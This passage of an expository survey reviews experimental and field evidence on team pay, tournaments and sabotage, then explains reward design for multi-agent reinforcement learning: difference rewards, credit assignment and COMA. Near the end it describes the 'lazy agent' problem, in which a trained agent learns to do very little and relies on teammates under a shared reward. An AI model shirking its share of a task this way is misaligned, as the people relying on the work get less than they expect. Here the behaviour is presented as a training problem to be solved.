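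A group's history mattered too. Groups whose average effort had fallen below 10 under revenue sharing started the next scheme about 19 points lower than groups that had finished between 30 and 40. But members of groups that moved to revenue sharing tended to slack whatever they had done before. An employer who replaces a bad scheme may therefore have to wait for the benefits, and a group's record of high effort gives little protection against a bad scheme.

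Monitoring worked when checks were frequent. The median worker then chose 75, as predicted, whether the frequent checks came first or second. With rare checks, the median was close to zero among people who had already experienced frequent ones, but sometimes higher among beginners. At these wages, a risk-neutral worker should work only if the chance of a check is above 0.6. Checking that often is expensive, because the wage of 112.5 francs equals all the revenue a fully working employee brings in, leaving nothing to pay for the checks. The evidence is thin, since only 30 students took part in this part of the experiment.

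Unlike competition between teams, competition within a team may leave teammates without a common interest. *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams* (2024) studies teams whose members differ in ability and can help one another. Competitive bonuses generally did worse than non-competitive pay, because a larger bonus did not raise effort enough to make up for the lost help. This supports Itoh's point that the case for relative pay weakens when colleagues can affect each other's results.

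### Small stakes and short relationships

There is little doubt that changes in pay changed behaviour in these experiments. It is less clear how much the distance from equilibrium matters, because mistakes often cost people very little. In the New York experiment, a franc was worth 0.71 cents. Under revenue sharing, someone who chose 34.9 instead of 12.5 lost about 3.5 cents a round, and someone who chose 18.6 lost about a quarter of a cent. In Lyon, a contestant who gave up against a rival choosing 48 lost about 8 euro cents. People might come closer to the equilibrium if a mistake cost them a month's wages, though larger stakes might also make them more afraid of risk.

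Paying for a chosen number also leaves out boredom, pride and skill, so some experimenters use real tasks instead. *The Incentive Effects of Affirmative Action in a Real-Effort Tournament* reports an experiment in which children from two schools competed at a task that only one school had taught. Some contests included bonuses to offset this difference. But with real tasks, the experimenter doesn't know each person's cost of effort, so she cannot calculate the exact equilibrium.

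Most participants are also strangers who cannot talk or see each other's effort. Nalbantian and Schotter acknowledge that real colleagues set norms together and may watch one another more closely than a manager can. This could make revenue sharing work better than it did in their laboratory, since colleagues who share the proceeds have a reason to object to slacking. It could also make collusion easier, which would make relative pay work worse.

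## Field experiments in workplaces and schools

In a field experiment, researchers or managers change the pay of people who are doing their ordinary jobs. The stakes are larger than in the laboratory, and colleagues know each other and can often see each other work. But the employer usually decides which pay schemes are possible, and sometimes the order in which workers experience them.

### Fruit pickers on relative pay

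Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, studied 142 workers on a British fruit farm. For the first half of the season, a picker's pay depended on how his speed compared with the average on his field that day:

pay = F × (own picking rate / average picking rate),

where F is what an average picker earned. Halfway through the season the farm switched to a piece rate per kilogram.

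Suppose 40 people pick a field at the same speed and one of them speeds up by 10 percent. His pay rises by about 9.7 percent, nearly as much as under a piece rate. But the average speed rises too, so the other 39 each lose about 0.25 percent of their pay. Their losses add up to exactly his gain, because the farm pays out 40F however much fruit the group picks.

A selfish picker should therefore work almost equally hard under both schemes if a kilogram earns him about the same under each. A picker who cared about the other 39 as much as about himself would have no reason to hurry under relative pay. The average worker was at least 50 percent more productive under the piece rate. Bandiera and her co-authors concluded that pickers on relative pay had partly taken into account the harm they did to others.

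They tested this explanation by looking at who worked next to whom. Under relative pay, people picked more slowly when more of the workers around them were their friends. This did not happen under the piece rate, where picking fast doesn't lower anyone else's pay.

Either kindness or an unspoken agreement to go slow would produce this pattern, and the farm's crops helped to tell them apart. Some fruit grew on bushes tall and dense enough to hide pickers from their neighbours, while other fruit grew low enough for them to watch each other. Workers held back only where they could see each other. Workers motivated by kindness should also have slowed down where they were hidden, so the result fits the theory that relative pay encourages collusion among people who can observe each other's effort.

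The main doubt is that everyone changed schemes on the same day, so anything else that changed in the middle of the season could have affected the comparison. But it is hard to see how a change in the weather or in the workers' experience would also explain the effect of friends. The test of visibility is less convincing because it compares different crops.

### Team prizes and the choice of teammates

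If friends try not to let their effort harm each other, an employer might do better to put them in the same team and pay them for its output. *Team Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2012) examined this in an experiment with a leading British soft-fruit producer in the 2005 season.

Pickers worked in teams of five and shared a team piece rate equally. Each picked his own row, so one worker's speed did not affect how much another could pick. Workers chose their teams every week, and a team could form only if all five members agreed. From 4 August, the farm posted a daily chart of each team's productivity. From 2 September, it also gave a weekly cash prize to the most productive team at each of its two sites and for each of two types of fruit. The prize was worth between 5 and 22 percent of a team's weekly earnings, depending on how one counts its chance of winning.

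Both changes made workers more likely to choose teammates of similar ability and less likely to choose friends. The average team contained two pairs of friends before the charts went up and one pair afterwards. The charts probably had this effect because workers cared about their team's position, not because they learned who was fast. The charts showed only team totals, and workers had already had two months to watch each other pick.

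Bandiera and colleagues estimate that the charts alone lowered average productivity by 14 percent, after controlling for the pickers' experience, the state of the fields and a time trend. Adding the prizes then raised productivity by 24 percent.

The fall has a simple explanation in their model. Suppose two friends share their pay equally, and each values a pound for the other as much as 50 pence for himself. When the pair earns an extra pound, each worker gets 50 pence and values his friend's 50 pence at 25, so the pound is worth 75 pence to him. With a stranger, it would be worth only 50. If stronger incentives lead him to leave his friend for a faster stranger, they must be more than 50 percent stronger than before to raise average effort. The charts seem to have been strong enough to break up friendships but too weak to make up for the free riding that followed.

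Teams differed widely around these averages. The next table shows the estimated changes at different points in the productivity distribution, again after allowing for conditions.

| Team's place in the distribution | Charts, compared with team piece rate alone | Prizes added to charts | Both, compared with team piece rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −34% | No clear effect | −33% |
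| Median | No clear effect | +31% | +30% |
| 75th percentile | No clear effect | +38% | +32% |
| 90th percentile | No clear effect | +46% | +42% |

Slow workers no longer worked with their faster friends but with other slow workers, who had less reason to consider their interests. After the prizes were introduced, fewer workers said in a survey that they pushed their teammates to work hard, but the share who strongly agreed that they felt happy about their work rose from 7 percent to 21 percent.

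Fourteen teams stayed together through all three periods. The charts had no clear effect on these teams' productivity, while the prizes raised it by about 25 percent. This suggests that the charts lowered productivity mainly by changing who worked with whom. But teams that chose to stay together were unusual, and the others might have responded differently from them even if they had stayed together too.

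The economists compared the same farm under different schemes at different times, using 2,914 daily records from 407 teams. They did not assign teams to schemes at random, because workers would have noticed and reacted to what others were offered. Productivity fell and then rose, which a steady seasonal trend cannot explain, and records from the year before show no similar changes on the same dates.

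The total effect of charts and prizes is much less certain than the effect of either step. The estimated gain in average productivity is 6 percent, but with a standard error of 13 percentage points, the true effect could be a substantial loss or a substantial gain. Competition between teams clearly raised effort in Nalbantian and Schotter's laboratory, but the experimenters had fixed the teams. Team prizes may therefore be less effective if workers can choose their teammates.

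### A team bonus in bakery shops

In *Team Incentives and Performance*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned a team bonus at a German bakery chain with 193 shops and 1,300 employees. The chain was losing customers to discount supermarkets. It measured each shop's sales but not each assistant's, and it had always paid its sales staff fixed hourly wages. Some managers expected free riding to make a team bonus useless.

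Friebel and colleagues describe the design in their earlier working paper. They ranked the shops by predicted sales, paired neighbours in the ranking, and randomly chose one shop in each pair for the bonus. From April to June 2014, 97 shops could earn the bonus and 96 could not. A shop that met its monthly sales target got €100, plus €50 for each percentage point above the target, up to €300. Staff shared the money in proportion to their hours.

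These incentives are weak for any one person. An average shop sold about €27,000 worth of goods a month and had about five eligible staff. Raising sales by another percentage point meant selling €270 more, and each eligible employee would get about €10 for it.

Sales nevertheless rose by about 3 percent compared with the other shops, and so did the number of customers. The effect was 2.9 percent in April, 3.7 percent in May and 2.9 percent in June. Sales per customer hardly changed, so the staff were not persuading people to buy more. Most of the shops were inside supermarkets and had to keep the supermarkets' hours, so they could not open longer either.

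Friebel and colleagues think that staff served customers faster and that fewer customers left because of queues. Assistants said in interviews that a queue moves faster if one person takes the money while another hands over the goods. In quiet periods they could also bake bread or make sandwiches for the next shift. According to Itoh's theory, collective pay can encourage this sort of help. An individual bonus might have discouraged it.

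The bonus was profitable. Over three months the extra sales came to about €239,000, which brought in €134,000 in operating profit. Against this, the chain paid:

- €35,150 in bonuses to the shop teams;
- €23,280 more to shop supervisors, whose existing bonuses also depended on sales;
- about €4,500 more to district and top managers;
- about €25,000 in one-off costs, such as printing and managers' time.

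The net gain was therefore about €45,700. The published figure of $2.10 in profit per dollar of bonus excludes the one-off costs. Including them, each euro spent brought in about €1.52, though the chain would not have to pay those costs again every quarter.

The effect was 5.5 percent in towns with more than 60,000 inhabitants, 3.8 percent in middle-sized towns and zero in villages. City shops probably have busier peaks and more competitors nearby, so faster service wins more customers. The effect was also larger in shops with younger staff, and it was smallest in the shops that had most easily met their targets in the past.

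The bonus had, if anything, more effect in larger shops, although a simple model of free riding predicts that each person works less hard in a larger team. Total effort can still rise with team size, especially if the members' efforts are complements.

About 30 percent of the staff held "mini-jobs", which are tax-free up to €450 a month, and the chain excluded these workers from the bonus for tax reasons. The bonus had no effect in shops where they worked a large share of the hours. Its effect fell by more than the smaller number of eligible staff would explain, which suggests that an assistant's effort is less productive when a colleague does not also work harder, and that eligible staff failed to get their ineligible colleagues to do so.

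These comparisons between kinds of shop are weaker evidence than the average effect. The researchers randomly assigned the bonus, but not the town, the staff's age or the number of mini-jobs, so shops that differ in one of these may also differ in other ways.

Several checks supported the average effect. If staff had timed their sales to qualify for the bonus, many shops should have finished just above the target and few just below it. Results up to half a percent above the target were more common in shops with the bonus (7.5 percent, compared with 4.5 percent), but there was no matching shortage of results just below it. Shops with the bonus also more often exceeded the sales level at which the bonus stopped rising. Few employees in the other shops seem to have heard about the scheme, and sales in the two groups converged after the chain extended it to every shop in July.

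The main limitation is that the experiment compared the team bonus only with no bonus. It shows that free riding did not prevent the team bonus from paying for itself, but not whether individual bonuses or a contest between shops would have done better. Some of the extra customers probably came from competitors, so the chain's gain may overstate the gain to the economy.

### Tournaments among teachers

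Employers can often observe each teacher's individual results, unlike those of the bakery's assistants. *Performance Pay and Teachers' Effort, Productivity, and Grading Ethics* (Lavy, 2009) studied a programme in Israel that paid cash bonuses to teachers whose students did well in the high-school matriculation exams. Of the 629 teachers in the programme, 302 won awards.

In the programme Lavy describes, teachers competed against others who taught the same subject. The programme judged them by their students' pass rate and average score, and fixed the total prize money for each tournament in advance. Rankings took account of the students' backgrounds, so a teacher with weak students could win if those students did better than expected.

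Since the scores were available, the programme could have paid a set sum for each point of improvement. Paying by rank instead made the cost certain, however much results improved, and nobody had to decide in advance what a point was worth in English or mathematics. Ranking teachers within a subject also filters out common shocks, such as an unusually hard exam.

The programme chose schools with poor results, so simply comparing them with other schools would be misleading, as Lavy warns in *Paying for Performance*, an earlier version of the study. A school qualified if its officially recorded earlier matriculation rate was below a cutoff, but the records contained errors. One school might therefore have qualified while another with the same true rate just missed out. Lavy used these errors as a substitute for random assignment.

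The bonuses led more students to take the exams, raised the pass rate among those who did, and raised average scores. Teachers changed their methods and taught more after school. Lavy also compared the marks teachers gave their own students with marks in the external exams, and found no signs that teachers had inflated the marks they gave.

His estimates are reliable only if the errors in the records were accidental. They also come from weak schools, which may have had more room to improve. As in the bakery, the alternative was no bonus, so the study does not show that ranking worked better than a payment for each point would have.

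*Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) compared two teacher incentive schemes in a nationally representative experiment in Tanzania's public primary schools. One scheme, called Pay for Percentile, was a tournament that ranked each student against others who had started at a similar level. The other set several proficiency thresholds and paid teachers for each one a student passed.

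Both schemes raised test scores among students at all starting levels. In theory the tournament should do better, because under a threshold scheme teachers may concentrate on students who are close to passing a threshold. The threshold scheme probably helped students at all levels because it had several thresholds, so most students were near one. An education ministry that finds thresholds easier to explain and administer may therefore lose little by using them.

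### Marking down rivals

Teams on the fruit farm had little opportunity for sabotage, since each picked its own rows and scales recorded the weight. Office workers often have more, because their colleagues' opinions may count towards their pay or promotion. *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2010) examined this kind of sabotage in a short real-effort experiment with students. The experiment is closer to laboratory work than to a field experiment, but the participants could harm each other in a realistic way.

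Participants prepared letters and addressed envelopes for half an hour, for either a piece rate or a piece rate plus a prize for the best performer. In some sessions, they also counted and rated one another's work, and these counts and ratings affected pay. An outside expert assessed the quality of the envelopes separately, so the researchers could tell when a participant had marked a rival down unfairly.

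The prize increased effort only when participants did not judge each other. When they judged each other, those competing for the prize were more likely to understate their rivals' work. They also worked less hard, since a worker gains little from an extra envelope if his rivals will not count it.

The main doubt is whether people would behave like this towards colleagues they will see again. A worker who expects to be rated next month has a reason to rate others fairly, or to agree with his colleagues to all give each other high marks. The first fruit-picker study suggests that such restraint can be considerable, but the pickers in it often worked beside their friends. Tying a prize to peer ratings therefore looks riskiest among people who barely know each other.

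### What the comparisons can separate

The first fruit-picker study and the experiment in Tanzania directly compare different ways of linking pay to results. The bakery and the Israeli schools instead introduced a bonus where there had been none, so people may have responded partly to the extra money or to their employer's attention. To test team pay against individual pay, an employer would need to be able to measure individual results and keep average pay the same under both schemes.

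The second study of fruit pickers separates the effect of a ranking from that of a prize, because the farm introduced them a month apart, but it cannot show what a prize would have done without an earlier public ranking. It also shows that a lot can depend on who works with whom. The bakery study avoids this complication because headquarters assigned staff to shops, and staff did not move between them.

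None of these studies measures well how a scheme changes who works at a firm over several years. The fruit pickers rarely left before the season ended, and staff turnover at the bakery did not change during the three-month experiment. Such changes can matter a great deal, as they did at the auto-glass company Lazear studied. If pay by rank attracts confident people, or team pay attracts those who hope to rely on others, a short experiment with existing staff will not detect it.

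## Records from firms, farms and sport

Company records and sports results can cover several years and large sums of money. But nobody assigned the pay schemes at random, so researchers have to judge whether a scheme changed people's behaviour or the people under it were already different.

### A garment plant that moved to teams

Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003), in *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, studied a garment plant that moved over three years from individual piece rates to teams paid a group piece rate. Workers' productivity rose by 14 percent on average, although free-rider theory suggests it should have fallen.

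The most productive workers tended to join teams first, so simply comparing teams with the remaining individual workers would be misleading. If fast workers sew 120 pieces a day, slow ones sew 80, and only the fast ones join teams, the teams will look 50 percent more productive even if nobody's speed has changed. Hamilton and colleagues therefore compared workers' output in teams with their own earlier output on individual pay, which removes lasting differences in ability.

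In this comparison, the early joiners may also have been the people who gained most from teamwork. The improvement was largest in the earliest teams and shrank as more workers joined, so the first teams' results would have overstated the gains in later teams.

The plant changed how people worked as well as how it paid them, which may explain the apparent conflict with free riding. Hamilton and colleagues think that teams used collaborative skills that are worth little when people work alone. For example, a team member can help wherever unfinished work is piling up, or teach a slower colleague a better method. Among teams with the same average ability, those with a wider mix of abilities were more productive, which fits this explanation. The fruit pickers had less to gain from such help because each picked a separate row.

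When several workers handle a garment in turn, a team's output also depends heavily on its slowest stage. As described earlier, equal shares give everyone the right incentive in the extreme case where output depends only on the lowest effort. Some workers at the plant may still have free ridden, but if so, the gains from working together outweighed the loss.

Many of the fast workers who joined teams early earned less there than they had alone. Hamilton and colleagues infer that these workers valued something about teamwork besides the money. Team pay may therefore not drive away the best workers, at least where teamwork makes the work more pleasant.

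### Chicken growers paid by comparison

Knoeber and Thurman (1994), in *Testing the Theory of Tournaments*, used records from farmers who raised chickens under contract. The company supplied the chicks and feed, and the farmers supplied the chicken houses and labour. According to Kirstein (2009), in *Turniertheorie*, the data cover 75 farmers and 1,174 flocks between November 1981 and December 1985.

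The company paid growers by the pound of live chicken, at a rate that depended on how their costs per pound, mainly for feed, compared with other growers'. Until June 1984 it ran a tournament among growers whose flocks went to slaughter within the same ten days, dividing them into four groups by cost. For most of this period, the group with the highest costs got 2.6 cents a pound, and each successive group got 0.3 cents more, up to 3.5 cents for the group with the lowest costs.

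The company then changed to a linear formula. A grower with average costs got 3.2 cents a pound. The rate rose in proportion to how far a grower's costs were below the average and fell in proportion to how far they were above it, but never below 2.6 cents.

In theory, only the differences between prizes affect effort. The company twice raised the level of pay without changing these differences, by 0.15 cents a pound in early 1982 and by 0.2 cents in November 1984. Performance did not detectably change either time, though it did change when the company replaced the tournament with the formula. This supports the theory, but the records cover only a few months before the first rise, so a small effect would have been hard to detect.

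The theory also predicts that weaker contestants will take more risks. A grower who expects to finish in the bottom group loses nothing if a gamble fails and may move up a group if it succeeds. Weaker growers' costs varied more from flock to flock under the tournament, as predicted, but also under the linear formula, which was supposed to remove the reason to gamble.

Kirstein suggests that the pay floor gave weak growers a reason to take risks even under the formula. A simpler possibility is that they had less control over their flocks. The records show how much costs varied but not which risks growers chose, so the simpler explanation also weakens the apparent support from the tournament years.

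Finally, the theory predicts that an organiser will try to even out an unequal tournament. Abler growers received larger flocks, and larger flocks tended to do worse, so flock size could have worked as a handicap. The company also influenced who competed with whom through its choice of when to deliver chicks. Both practices became less pronounced under the linear formula, when there was less reason for them. The company might have trusted good growers with more birds anyway, but that does not explain the change.

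### Prize money in golf

Golf is convenient for testing tournament theory because scores measure how well each player performed as well as where he finished. *Do Tournaments Have Incentive Effects?* (Ehrenberg and Bognanno, 1990) studied 39 tournaments on the 1984 men's tour in the United States. Total prize money ranged from $200,000 to $800,000 per tournament, but the tournaments divided it in almost the same proportions. In a $400,000 tournament, finishing second instead of third paid $16,000 more, while finishing 22nd instead of 23rd paid only $400 more.

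In golf tournaments, an extra $100,000 in total prize money was associated with scores about 1.1 strokes lower over four rounds, after allowing for the course, the weather, the player's ability and the strength of the field. Prize money had little or no effect on scores in the first two rounds. Ehrenberg and Bognanno suggest that it matters more in the later rounds, when tired players find it harder to concentrate.

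They also looked at the last round separately. Two players with the same scores after three rounds can have very different amounts at stake, depending on how the others have played. A player whose potential gain from moving up was one standard deviation above the average scored 1.0 to 1.7 strokes lower in the last round, on most of the measures used. This effect appeared only among players whose past wins guaranteed them entry to any tournament that season and the next. The others also had to worry about qualifying for the next season, so the prizes are a poorer measure of their incentives.

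The last-round result depends on a statistical correction, without which many of the estimates would have had the opposite sign. If a player is near the lead despite mediocre scores, the course has probably been hard for everyone, and it may still be hard on the last day. High stakes can therefore go with worse scores even if money makes people play better. Ehrenberg and Bognanno dealt with such problems by using only the differences in stakes that they could predict from things like total prize money, the course and the players' ability.

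The whole-tournament estimate is also less certain than the number of players suggests. Everyone in a tournament plays for the same total purse on the same course, so the estimate effectively compares only 39 tournaments. When Ehrenberg and Bognanno averaged the scores within each tournament, the estimate stayed the same size but fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

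The effect also seems rather large. If the relationship is linear, players should score 6.6 strokes lower in an $800,000 tournament than in a $200,000 one, with nearly all of the improvement in the last two rounds. Some of this may reflect differences between rich and poor tournaments that the controls missed. However, Ehrenberg and Bognanno (1990), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournaments Revisited*, found similar effects of total prize money and last-round stakes on the 1987 European tour.

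### Playing against a superstar

If incentives are weaker in unequal contests, golfers might try less hard when they have little hope of winning. In *Quitters Never Win*, Brown (2011) tested this by comparing other golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, who dominated the sport in the early 2000s. When Woods played, their scores were about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round and 0.8 strokes worse over the whole tournament. Brown found no evidence that media attention or riskier play explained the difference.

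Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, repeated the analysis with more tournaments and allowed for conditions that affect everyone in a tournament. For example, organisers move the holes from day to day, so many players' bad scores on one afternoon may have a single cause. The paper also covers women's golf, where Annika Sörenstam was at least as dominant as Woods. The table shows the estimated effect of a superstar on the scores of the highest-ranked golfers, in strokes, with standard errors in brackets.

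| | First round | Whole tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Woods, Brown | 0.60 (0.28) | 1.36 (0.73) |
| Woods, Babington and colleagues, sample similar to Brown's | 0.87 (0.36) | 1.17 (1.06) |
| Woods, Babington and colleagues, more tournaments | 0.68 (0.35) | 1.09 (1.03) |
| Sörenstam, Babington and colleagues | 0.12 (0.43) | −0.57 (0.93) |

Brown's standard errors in the table do not account for conditions shared by players in the same tournament, though she reported similar findings with another method. With the stricter method and more tournaments, the first-round effect of Woods is only weakly significant, and the effect over the whole tournament could easily be due to chance. But it could also be as large as Brown estimated, so the new analysis makes her conclusion uncertain but does not refute it.

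Babington and colleagues found no reliable evidence that racing against Hermann Maier or Lindsey Vonn discouraged the best skiers. The lowest-ranked men were about 8 percentage points more likely to finish a downhill race when Maier took part.

Even in theory, a superstar does not necessarily discourage everyone else. If there is a second prize, the others can compete for it, and in golf it is 60 percent of the first prize. With more than two contestants, a stronger favourite can also lead some of the others to try harder.

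### Motor racing and risk

Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, studied 28 races from the 1990 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series. They measured the prize spread as the difference between the average prize for the top 20 drivers and the average prize for the rest. When the spread was below its average of about $11,400, an extra $1,000 went with an improvement of almost five places in drivers' results, but above the average it made hardly any difference.

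These figures are hard to interpret because the drivers' average place stays the same even if everyone tries harder. Becker and Huselid multiplied each driver's place by a number that was larger in slower races, so any improvement in the average must come largely from this adjustment or from differences in who took part.

They therefore also studied another series, IMSA, in which some races last a fixed time and the distance each car travels is recorded. An extra $1,000 in the prize gap between the top five and the rest went with an increase in speed of about 1.9 miles per hour, compared with an average speed of 65. Distance in a fixed time is a better measure of performance, but the analysis did not allow for how twisty each circuit was. If the richest races took place on the fastest circuits, prize money would seem to make drivers faster even if it did not.

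Larger prizes may also encourage dangerous driving. After an accident, NASCAR drivers must slow down and stop overtaking while crews clear the track. Becker and Huselid measured risk by the number of laps driven under this rule. At very high prize spreads, an extra $1,000 was associated with about 4.5 more of these laps, an increase of more than 10 percent. At lower spreads, larger prizes were associated with fewer.

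The evidence for extra danger is weak. All but three races had spreads between $8,000 and $13,000, so the increase at very high spreads apparently comes from at most three races. Becker and Huselid also left out the season's richest race, at Daytona, and the effect was considerably smaller when they included it. They add that promoters may not mind some extra accidents, because spectators like excitement.

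### Sabotage in judo

Sabotage is hard to study in firms because people hide it. The economist Matthias Sutter and his co-authors instead studied 1,422 fights at the Judo World Championships. A fighter can break up an opponent's attack in an unsportsmanlike way, and a rule change in 2009 let fighters do this once without consequence.

Fighters used such sabotage much more after the change. Weaker fighters were more likely to use it, and stronger ones were more likely to suffer it. This would make sense if a fighter who will probably lose on skill gains more from stopping the opponent than from attacking.

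Laboratory experiments had shown that sabotage rises with the prize spread. The judo records show that it also depends on how much the saboteur stands to lose, which an employer may find easier to change than the prizes. The main weakness of this evidence is that the rule applied to everyone at once, so something else that changed in 2009 could have contributed to the result.

### Executives and their rivals

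The informativeness principle suggests that a company should not reward its chief executive for luck that the whole industry shares. Fleckinger and colleagues note that some firms explicitly compare their results with competitors' when they set executive pay. Paying executives in ordinary shares still rewards them for shared luck, because the shares also gain value when the whole industry has a good year.

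Economists long had to infer from pay itself whether boards compared executives' results with those of rival firms. If boards did, an executive's pay should rise with the firm's own results and fall with its rivals' results. Many early tests found little sign that better results at rivals lowered pay. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported in 2001 that executives' pay rose with gains they had not caused, such as those oil companies made when the oil price went up.

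These tests can fail to detect pay based on relative performance if researchers choose the wrong rivals. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8 between two agents' luck, the best contract lowered pay by 0.47 for each unit the peer produced. Suppose a board uses this contract, but a researcher compares the firm with a broad industry index that has a correlation of 0.5 with both the firm and its true peer. The researcher will find that pay falls by just 0.06 for each unit of the index, which would be easy to miss in noisy data. Ana Albuquerque found in 2009 that the evidence for pay based on relative performance became clearer when she compared firms with others of similar size in the same industry.

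Disclosure rules introduced in the United States in 2006 let researchers check more directly whether companies used relative performance to set executive pay. Guojin Gong, Laura Li and Jae Yong Shin found that about a quarter of the large and medium-sized companies they studied explicitly reported doing so. Early tests had therefore missed this practice.

The choice of peers also affects how much a company gains. In the same example, a peer with a correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.8 would raise the surplus by only about a sixth as much. A board that wants to be generous can pick peers that are easy to beat.

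A company may have good reasons not to compare its executives with close rivals. Holmström points out that executives should respond to some kinds of shared luck, such as the oil price. Executives paid to beat a competitor might also start a price war that hurts their own firm, as long as it hurts the competitor more.

### Who takes part and what the records measure

Simple averages can be misleading about Woods's effect on his rivals. Among highly ranked golfers who reached the final rounds, Babington and colleagues found that scores averaged 7.6 under par when Woods was absent and 1.6 under par when he played. The 6-stroke gap shrinks to about 1 after adjusting for the course, the purse, the weather and the strength of the field. Most of the gap arose because Woods chose harder tournaments.

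Firms choose their pay schemes too. Becker and Huselid point out that if tournaments are most common where they work best, comparing firms that use them with firms that don't can give the wrong answer about their effect. A NASCAR official told them that the sport offers prizes because they motivate drivers. Becker and Huselid also note that tournaments should be most useful where individual performance is hard to observe, but researchers need to observe performance to test whether tournaments work. This is one reason so much of the evidence comes from sport, where results are public. Effort in sport comes in short bursts, though, while a manager competing for promotion may have to keep it up for years with few people noticing.

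Records can, however, show how organisers and participants adapt to a scheme. Most experiments prevent this by fixing the rules and the contestants. The poultry company adjusted flock sizes and delivery dates, and fast garment workers accepted lower pay to join teams. On the 1984 golf tour, players with guaranteed entry were more likely to enter tournaments with larger purses, while players without it were less likely to. A sponsor who offers more prize money may therefore get a stronger field even if no player tries harder.

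## Training experiments with several AI agents

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries an action and receives a number as its reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it takes well-rewarded actions more often. Ray's model of AI teams assumes that agents respond to incentives, and training makes them do so. A designer who trains several agents on one task must decide what reward each gets, much as the wholesaler must decide what to pay each salesperson.

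### How a training reward differs from pay

The designer doesn't have to pay out the rewards used in training, so she can give each of ten agents the whole team's result as its reward. Budget balance forbids this in a partnership, where the partners' shares must add up to the team's result. With this reward, each agent gains exactly when the team gains, so in principle it has no reason to free ride.

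Other obstacles to designing pay for people also don't apply to an agent in training. It can't turn the job down, its reward can be negative, and it doesn't need compensation for risk. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, write that the designer controls the agents' entire "psychology", so she doesn't need the mechanisms economists use to get people to reveal information honestly.

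Effort also doesn't reduce a program's reward unless the designer subtracts a penalty for it. Without such a penalty, even equal sharing does no harm, because an agent that receives a tenth of the team's result gets the most when the whole result is highest. The ten partners in the earlier example worked too little only because effort was a burden to them.

The economic limits apply again when the reward stands for something scarce. Suppose a firm buys work from agents with ten different owners. The owners want money and can refuse a bad contract, and the firm can't pay each of them the full value of the result. An agent that pays for its own computing time but gets only a share of the result's value also has a reason to leave the work to others.

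### Working out who contributed

An agent rewarded for the whole team's result may still be unable to tell whether its own action helped, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Suppose ten agents each add 0 or 1 to the result, at random and with equal probability. Each agent's contribution has a variance of 0.25, so the other nine together add a variance of 2.25, or a standard deviation of 1.5, to the reward an agent learns from. Its own choice changes that reward by only 1. The agent must try each action about 18 times before the difference between them is twice its standard error. With a hundred agents, it must try each about 200 times.

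Rewarding agents only for their own results would remove this noise, but it shares a drawback with individual pay. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) points out that agents rewarded this way have no reason to help others, or even to let them do their work. Under a team reward, however, a bad agent gets rewarded whenever the others do well.

The difference reward avoids both problems. Let G be the team's result. Agent i's reward is

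Dᵢ = G(everyone's actions) − G(the same actions, but with agent i's replaced by a default such as doing nothing).

The second term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so any change in the agent's action changes Dᵢ by exactly as much as it changes G, and the agent still pursues the team's goal. The subtraction also removes whatever the others would have achieved anyway. In the example, G is the agent's own contribution plus those of the other nine, and the second term is just those of the other nine. Dᵢ therefore equals the agent's own contribution, and one try of each action is enough.

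This resembles the budget breaker's rule of paying each agent the whole output and charging a fee. Here the fee is what the others would have produced without that agent, so it depends on their actions but not on the agent's own.

When contributions interact, difference rewards need not add up to the value of the result. If two robots must lift a table together and the lift is worth 1, each gets a difference reward of 1, for a total of 2. If neither is lifting, a robot that tries alone still gets zero, so they may never learn to lift the table. Like a collective bonus, a difference reward can therefore leave a team stuck in a bad equilibrium.

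The difference reward also takes work to compute. According to *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020), the designer needs either the complete reward function or a simulator that she can reset and run again with one action changed. The owner of a real warehouse, for example, can't rerun a past day with one robot removed. The designer must also choose the default action, and a poor choice can cause problems.

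### A crowded bar, and what came after

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested the difference reward on 168 agents who each choose one night a week to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x·exp(−x/6) to the group, which is highest when six agents come. With seven nights to choose from, the group does best when six agents come on each of six nights and the other 132 all come on the seventh.

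| Each agent's reward | Group's weekly result after 2,000 weeks, typical run |
|---|---|
| Difference reward | 13.05 |
| Whole group's result | 6.01 |
| Equal share of the chosen night's value | 3.25 |

Equal shares add up exactly to the group's result, as budget balance requires, but they did worst. An agent on the crowded night could always get more by moving to a better night, even though this lowered the value for everyone already there, so the agents ended up spread evenly, with about 24 on each night. Under the difference reward, a seventh visitor to a good night gets a small negative reward, while one more agent on the crowded night does almost no further harm, so the 132 agents there stay. People might not accept this arrangement, but the agents do not have the option of leaving.

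The group reward also reached the best result, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. It worked well with few agents and worse with more, as the calculation with ten agents would suggest.

Later methods learned each agent's contribution instead of calculating it. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), Sunehag, Lever and colleagues trained a network to split the team's expected reward into a part for each agent. They wanted to solve what they called the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns something useful first and a second then learns to do very little, because its early experiments get in the first agent's way and lower the team's reward. They attributed the problem to agents seeing only part of their surroundings, and they got better results with the decomposition than with a single value for the whole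 team.

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced COMA, a method that uses a second network, the critic, to predict the team's reward from everyone's actions. For each agent, COMA averages this prediction over all the actions the agent might have taken, holding the others' actions fixed. The agent's learning signal is the prediction for the action it chose minus this average. In the example with ten agents, the signal is +0.5 for adding 1 and −0.5 for adding 0. The designer doesn't have to choose a default action or rerun a simulator. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that subtracting the average doesn't bias learning, because the average doesn't depend on the action the agent took. In battles from the video game StarCraft, COMA learned faster than other methods of its type and performed better in the end. However,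 its critic becomes harder to train as the number of agents grows.

### Lazy language models

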